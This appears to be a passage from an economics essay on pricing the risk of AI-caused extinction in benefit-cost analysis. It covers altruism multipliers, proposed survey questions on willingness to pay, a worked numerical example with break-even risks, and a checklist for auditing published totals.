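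A related experiment does isolate one motive. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues offered people a choice between two futures with the same total number of people, who were equally happy. In one, a million people lived at a time for 300,000 years. In the other, a billion lived at a time for 300 years. People preferred the longer future. Concern for future individuals can't explain that preference, so some people must also value the continuation of humanity. Coleman and colleagues planned to test whether a longer future gives people a greater sense of meaning in their own lives. If it does, part of the preference is a private value of the kind Scheffler described.

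The most direct evidence about AI risk tolerance comes from an Australian survey of 933 people, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, and 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

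Self-interest could easily explain support for the delay. With Jones's $10 million value of a statistical life, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points is worth $450,000 to each person. A selfish person should support the delay unless waiting would cost them more than $45,000 a year.

Refusing the 1 percent gamble is harder to explain that way. For someone with 40 years left, accepting would mean a 99 percent chance of living 60 more years, which raises their expected remaining life to 59.4 years. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children or of humanity's future. They may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or have objected to gambling with everyone's lives at any odds. The offer combined a personal benefit with a social one, so we can't tell from the answers which consideration mattered.

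Noetel also reports that 94 percent of respondents said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Their answers show the safety standard they want, but not how much benefit they would give up to get it. None of these surveys on extinction and AI separates private value, concern for other living people and concern for humanity's future into amounts that an analyst could add.

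*Quantifying the Altruism Value for a Rare Pediatric Disease* (2025) shows one way to begin. It asked American adults who didn't intend to have more children what they would pay for government insurance to cover a new treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe childhood disease. Their answers came to $80 a year. Because the respondents didn't expect to have a child who needed the treatment, most of this was presumably concern for other people's families. But the figure could also include concern for future grandchildren and warm glow, and it doesn't distinguish pure altruism from concern only for the children's health.

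### A question set for AI risk

A survey about AI could combine these methods. It should ask about small changes in risk, because removing a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 to each person at Jones's rate, and few people could pay that. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 would be worth about $1,000, or $100 a year for ten years. The questions below assume that AI has a 10-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone within ten years, and that a safety program would cut this to 9 in 10,000 without delaying AI's benefits. Each of the first three questions should go to a different random group, so that nobody adjusts one answer to fit another.

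1. **"A medical test would lower your own chance of dying in the next ten years by 1 in 10,000. Nobody else can use it, and your family would be financially secure if you died. What is the most you would pay each year for ten years?"** This measures private value. Parents may still answer on behalf of children who would miss them. The answer also leaves out any special horror of everyone dying together.

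2. **"The AI safety program would lower everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000, including yours. Everyone else will pay exactly what their own extra safety is worth to them, so they will feel neither better nor worse off. What is the most you would pay each year?"** This is Johansson's wording, and it adds safety-focused concern. Many people will overlook the second sentence, or take it to mean that others have already covered the cost. A follow-up question should check whether they think the program leaves other people better off, worse off or the same.

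3. **"Suppose nobody else pays anything, and the same program goes ahead only if you pay. What is the most you would pay each year?"** This adds concern for others without any offset for what they pay. People won't really believe that a national program depends on them, so some will name the amount they usually give to charity.

4. **"A different policy would give every other person $100 a year and leave everyone's safety unchanged. You would get nothing, and it goes ahead only if you pay. What is the most you would pay each year?"** This measures concern for other people's money, so that the survey covers hopes for others as well as fears. Respondents may picture the money going to the rich, or resent being left out.

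5. **"Everyone alive today, and all their children and grandchildren, will live full lives whatever happens. After that, humanity might die out. A fund would lower the chance of this by 1 in 10,000, but only if you pay. What is the most you would pay each year?"** This measures concern for humanity's future. Some people will imagine their own great-grandchildren, or a last generation growing old with nobody to look after it. Others will offer nothing because they doubt that any fund could affect events so far away.

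6. **"AI would give everyone, including you, 20 more years of healthy life, but it might kill everyone first. Would you vote to allow it if the chance of that were 1 in 10,000? 1 in 1,000? 1 in 100? 1 in 10?"** This gives an all-things-considered risk tolerance, which belongs in a vote and not in a sum of private values. A person who refuses at every level may simply not believe in the 20 years, so the survey should ask about that too.

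The first three answers are enough to estimate the altruism multiplier if people are broadly alike. Suppose the averages are $100, $300 and $500, so that the third is five times the first, as in North Carolina. Concern for others' safety is then worth $400 (the third answer minus the first), and concern for what others pay is worth $200 (the third minus the second). The multiplier is (100 + 400)/(100 + 200), or about 1.7. Adding up answers to the second question would instead imply a multiplier of 3, and adding up answers to the third would imply 5.

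The fourth question tests whether people understood the second and third. If others' extra safety is worth about $100 a year to each of them, people should offer about $200 for the policy that gives everyone else $100. If they offer much less, many probably misread the second or third question.

The survey should ask another group about a program that cuts the risk by 2 in 10,000. Private values should then nearly double. If the offers hardly change, people are probably expressing how important AI safety seems to them, and scaling their answers up to a 5 percent risk would be meaningless.

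Warm glow is harder to remove. If it adds $100 to each of the second and third answers, the true amounts are $100, $200 and $400, and the multiplier falls from 1.7 to 1.3. Anonymous answers and real payments would reduce the problem, but real payments aren't possible here because nobody can sell a respondent a 1-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of extinction.

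## Working an example from individual values to a verdict

Suppose the world has 1,000 people, and an AI project carries a 1 percent risk of killing them all. AI is worth $150,000 to each of 600 people and $50,000 to each of the other 400. All the amounts in this example are invented except the $10 million value of a statistical life.

At $10 million per life, the risk costs each person $100,000, or $100 million altogether. The benefits are $90 million for the larger group and $20 million for the smaller one. Adding private values therefore gives a net gain of $10 million. Each percentage point of risk costs $100 million, so the project breaks even at a risk of 1.1 percent.

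The project passes a compensation test. The 600 winners gain $50,000 each and the 400 losers lose $50,000 each, so the winners could pay the losers $20 million and still be about $16,700 better off each. If they don't pay, 400 people take a bad gamble for the benefit of the rest. Bergstrom recommends using a benefit-cost test as a first step, then working out who would actually win and lose. John Hicks, who helped develop the compensation test, complained that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims" and that reformers had usually left the losers unpaid.

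### Adding people's concern for each other

Now suppose that everyone is a pure altruist who values a dollar gained or lost by any other person at a tenth of a cent. Across 999 others, this small concern adds up to almost as much as each person's concern for themselves. The formula for pure altruism multiplies private gains and losses by 1 + 0.001 × 999, or 1.999. Gains rise to $219.89 million and losses to $199.9 million. The net gain is $19.99 million, and the break-even risk is still 1.1 percent.

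If the analyst asks only what people would pay to protect each other, the multiplier applies only to the losses. The total becomes $110 million minus $199.9 million, a loss of $89.9 million, and the break-even risk falls to 0.55 percent. Under pure altruism, this is the one-sided mistake described earlier.

The same calculation is correct if people's altruism covers only each other's survival and AI's benefits are all material. Each of the 600 would then weigh $150,000 of benefits against $199,900 of harm and join the other 400 in opposing the project. The private total would still be a gain of $10 million.

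If people cared half as much about each other's money as about each other's safety, their altruism would no longer meet Jones-Lee's condition. The multiplier on benefits would be about 1.5, and the break-even risk would rise from 0.55 to 0.83 percent.

The answer also changes if some of AI's benefits are prevented deaths. Suppose AI medicine accounts for $60 million of the $110 million. At $10 million per life, it prevents six expected deaths, while a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 people causes ten. The net increase of four expected deaths is a loss of $40 million in private values. Safety-focused altruism roughly doubles that loss to $80 million but adds nothing to the remaining $50 million in material benefits. The net loss is about $30 million, and the break-even risk is 0.85 percent.

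*Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation* estimates a multiplier of two to three, so the multiplier of 1.999 is close to the bottom of that range. With a multiplier of three, the loss would be $70 million and the break-even risk would be 0.77 percent.

### Asking for percentages instead of dollars

The analyst could instead ask each person for the highest risk they would accept. Thinking only of themselves, the 600 would say 1.5 percent and the 400 would say 0.5 percent. The average is 1.1 percent, the same as the break-even risk from adding dollars.

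The two figures match only because everyone values a statistical life at the same amount. If the 600 valued it at $5 million, they would accept a 3 percent risk and the average answer would be 2 percent. But the project would break even at 1.6 percent, because the people who tolerate more risk would also lose less from each percentage point of it.

With everyone back at $10 million, pure altruism brings the tolerances closer together. Each of the 600 now counts $150,000 of their own benefits and a thousandth of everyone else's $109.85 million, for a total of $259,850. Each percentage point of risk costs them $199,900, so their tolerance is 1.30 percent. Each of the 400 counts $159,950 of benefits and has a tolerance of 0.80 percent. The average is still 1.1 percent.

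People who name an acceptable risk have already weighed the danger to others against the benefits to others, so concern for others doesn't inflate these answers. An analyst who halved the average to correct for altruism would get the mistaken 0.55 percent again.

If people care only about each other's survival and the benefits are all material, their answers fall to 0.75 and 0.25 percent. The average is 0.55 percent, which is correct in that case. So when people are equally altruistic and put the same price on risk, averaging their tolerances gives the right break-even risk even if the analyst doesn't know what kind of altruism they have. But this requires people to have a fairly good idea of what AI would do for everyone else.

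A vote can still give a different verdict. At a risk of 1.2 percent, the 600 pure altruists would vote for the project and win, although they could no longer afford to compensate the other 400.

### Adding humanity's future

The totals so far leave out people not yet born and humanity itself. Suppose we go back to private values alone, and each person counts the 1 percent risk as a further $20,000 loss because they want humanity to continue. This adds $20 million to the costs without counting anything twice. The $10 million gain becomes a $10 million loss, and the break-even risk falls to 0.92 percent.

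Returning to private values first keeps the analyst from applying the 1.999 multiplier to private gains and losses but not to the $20 million. With that mistake, the total would be a loss of only $10,000. Pure altruists care about each other's overall welfare, which here includes each other's fears for humanity, so the multiplier applies to the $20 million too. The break-even risk is then 0.92 percent again.

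The verdict depends on whether this concern is worth more than $10,000 per person, and a survey answer of $20,000 could easily be twice the true amount. Bergstrom describes a study in which researchers asked people why they had offered money to restore wildlife populations. About 40 percent said they wanted to do their fair share, and others described a warm glow from contributing to a good cause.

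The analyst could instead give future people their own entry. Suppose the 1 percent risk costs them $30 million. If the analyst leaves out the $20,000 for each living person, the total is a loss of $20 million and the break-even risk is 0.85 percent. If the analyst counts both, the loss is $40 million and the break-even risk is 0.73 percent.

Including both counts the future people twice if the $20,000 reflects sympathy for them. If $6,000 of it is instead for humanity's culture, adding only that $6,000 gives a loss of $26 million and a break-even risk of 0.81 percent.

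These calculations count only the danger to humanity's future. Suppose that AI's success would also be worth a total of $8 million to living people who care about that future. If their concern is valued at $20,000 and future people are not counted separately, benefits are $118 million and costs are $120 million. The loss shrinks to $2 million, and the break-even risk rises to 0.98 percent.

The separate entry needs the same treatment. If AI's success were worth $20 million to future people, their $30 million loss would shrink to $10 million, and the project would break even.

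Benefits to future people can far outweigh the added risk to them. In the 2023 working paper, Jones calculates how the acceptable risk changes when a planner discounts the future less, assuming AI brings unlimited consumption. With a curvature of 2, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too.

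### The results

| What the total includes | Net value at a 1% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private values | +$10m | 1.1% |
| Pure altruism, applied to benefits and risk | +$19.99m | 1.1% |
| Altruism applied to risk only | −$89.9m | 0.55% |
| Safety-focused altruism, with $60m of benefits from prevented deaths | about −$30m | 0.85% |
| Private values and concern for humanity's future | −$10m | 0.92% |
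| Private values and a separate entry for future people | −$20m | 0.85% |
| Private values, concern for humanity's future and the separate entry | −$40m | 0.73% |
| Private values and concern for humanity's future, including hopes for AI | −$2m | 0.98% |

The third row is correct only if people care solely about each other's survival and AI prevents no deaths.

The break-even risks differ by a factor of two, so how altruism is counted changes the verdict only if the actual risk is between 0.55 and 1.1 percent. Estimates of the actual risk vary much more. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With the benefits assumed here, the project would fail at either risk in every row.

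### How far to trust a flat price for risk

Every row uses a linear approximation, which prices a 1 percent risk at exactly 100 times a 1-in-10,000 risk. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* warns that this approximation is inaccurate for large changes in risk.

Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculates the size of the error for someone with $60,000 and a 1 percent chance of dying within the year. He assumes that the value of a statistical life starts at $10 million and changes in proportion to wealth. This person would pay $992 to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is almost exactly the flat price, but would pay $48,600 to eliminate the risk, which is about half the flat price. Hammitt doubts that people would pay even that much, since American households with about this income spend only $54,000 a year on everything.

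However, the AI project would add a risk instead of removing one. Applied to increases in risk, Hammitt's formula implies that the same person would need about $260,000 to accept an extra 1 percent risk. If all 1,000 people had $60,000 and AI's benefits were as good as cash, the private total would be a loss of $150 million instead of a gain of $10 million. The break-even risk would be 0.62 percent. For these people, using a flat price distorts the total more than any of the choices about altruism in the table.

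The error is much smaller if people can draw on future earnings as well as present savings. With $1 million of lifetime resources, they would pay about $95,000 to remove the risk and need about $106,000 to accept it. The project would then pass with about $4 million to spare, and it would break even at a risk of 1.04 percent.

A smaller correction applies if the $110 million arrives only when humanity survives. A 1 percent risk then reduces the expected benefits by $1.1 million, and the break-even risk falls from 1.10 to 1.09 percent.

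The private total also assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones's calculation depends on the same assumption, and compares the calculation with US spending on asteroid deflection. Chevalier estimates that spending about $3 billion cut the ten-year risk to the US population by 12 in a million, which implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life. The comparable part of Jones's calculation uses $7.5 million, ten times as much.

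This doesn't show that people care less about extinction than about separate deaths. Chevalier suggests that the public may be unable to judge such small probabilities, and that each country may leave the spending to others. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.

### Auditing a published total

1. Identify the decision. Jones's 2025 calculation of how much to spend on AI safety is right to leave out most of AI's benefits, because the spending doesn't delay them. A total for deciding whether to build AI must include them.

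2. List who has an entry. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, and note that a program too expensive for the United States alone could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

3. Find out whether the price of a life comes from wages or from a survey that may already include altruism.

4. Check for one-sided altruism by doubling the population. In the example, a population of 2,000 would lower the one-sided break-even risk from 0.55 to 0.37 percent and leave the balanced one at 1.1 percent. A one-sided total needs evidence that people care only about others' survival.

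5. Look for future people in more than one place. They may have a separate entry, appear in survey answers about grandchildren or humanity, and also lower the discount rate through an allowance for births. In Jones's simulations, adding one future generation raised the average best spending on AI safety from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of GDP, so a repeated entry could be expensive.

6. Check the size of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, where Hammitt's method suggests that a flat price is less than 10 percent too high. For risks of 1 percent or more, recalculate with a realistic budget and check whether people are avoiding the risk or accepting it.

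7. Recalculate with private values alone, then with a multiplier of 2 on all deaths, including those AI would prevent. If the verdict changes, look for evidence about which kind of altruism people have.
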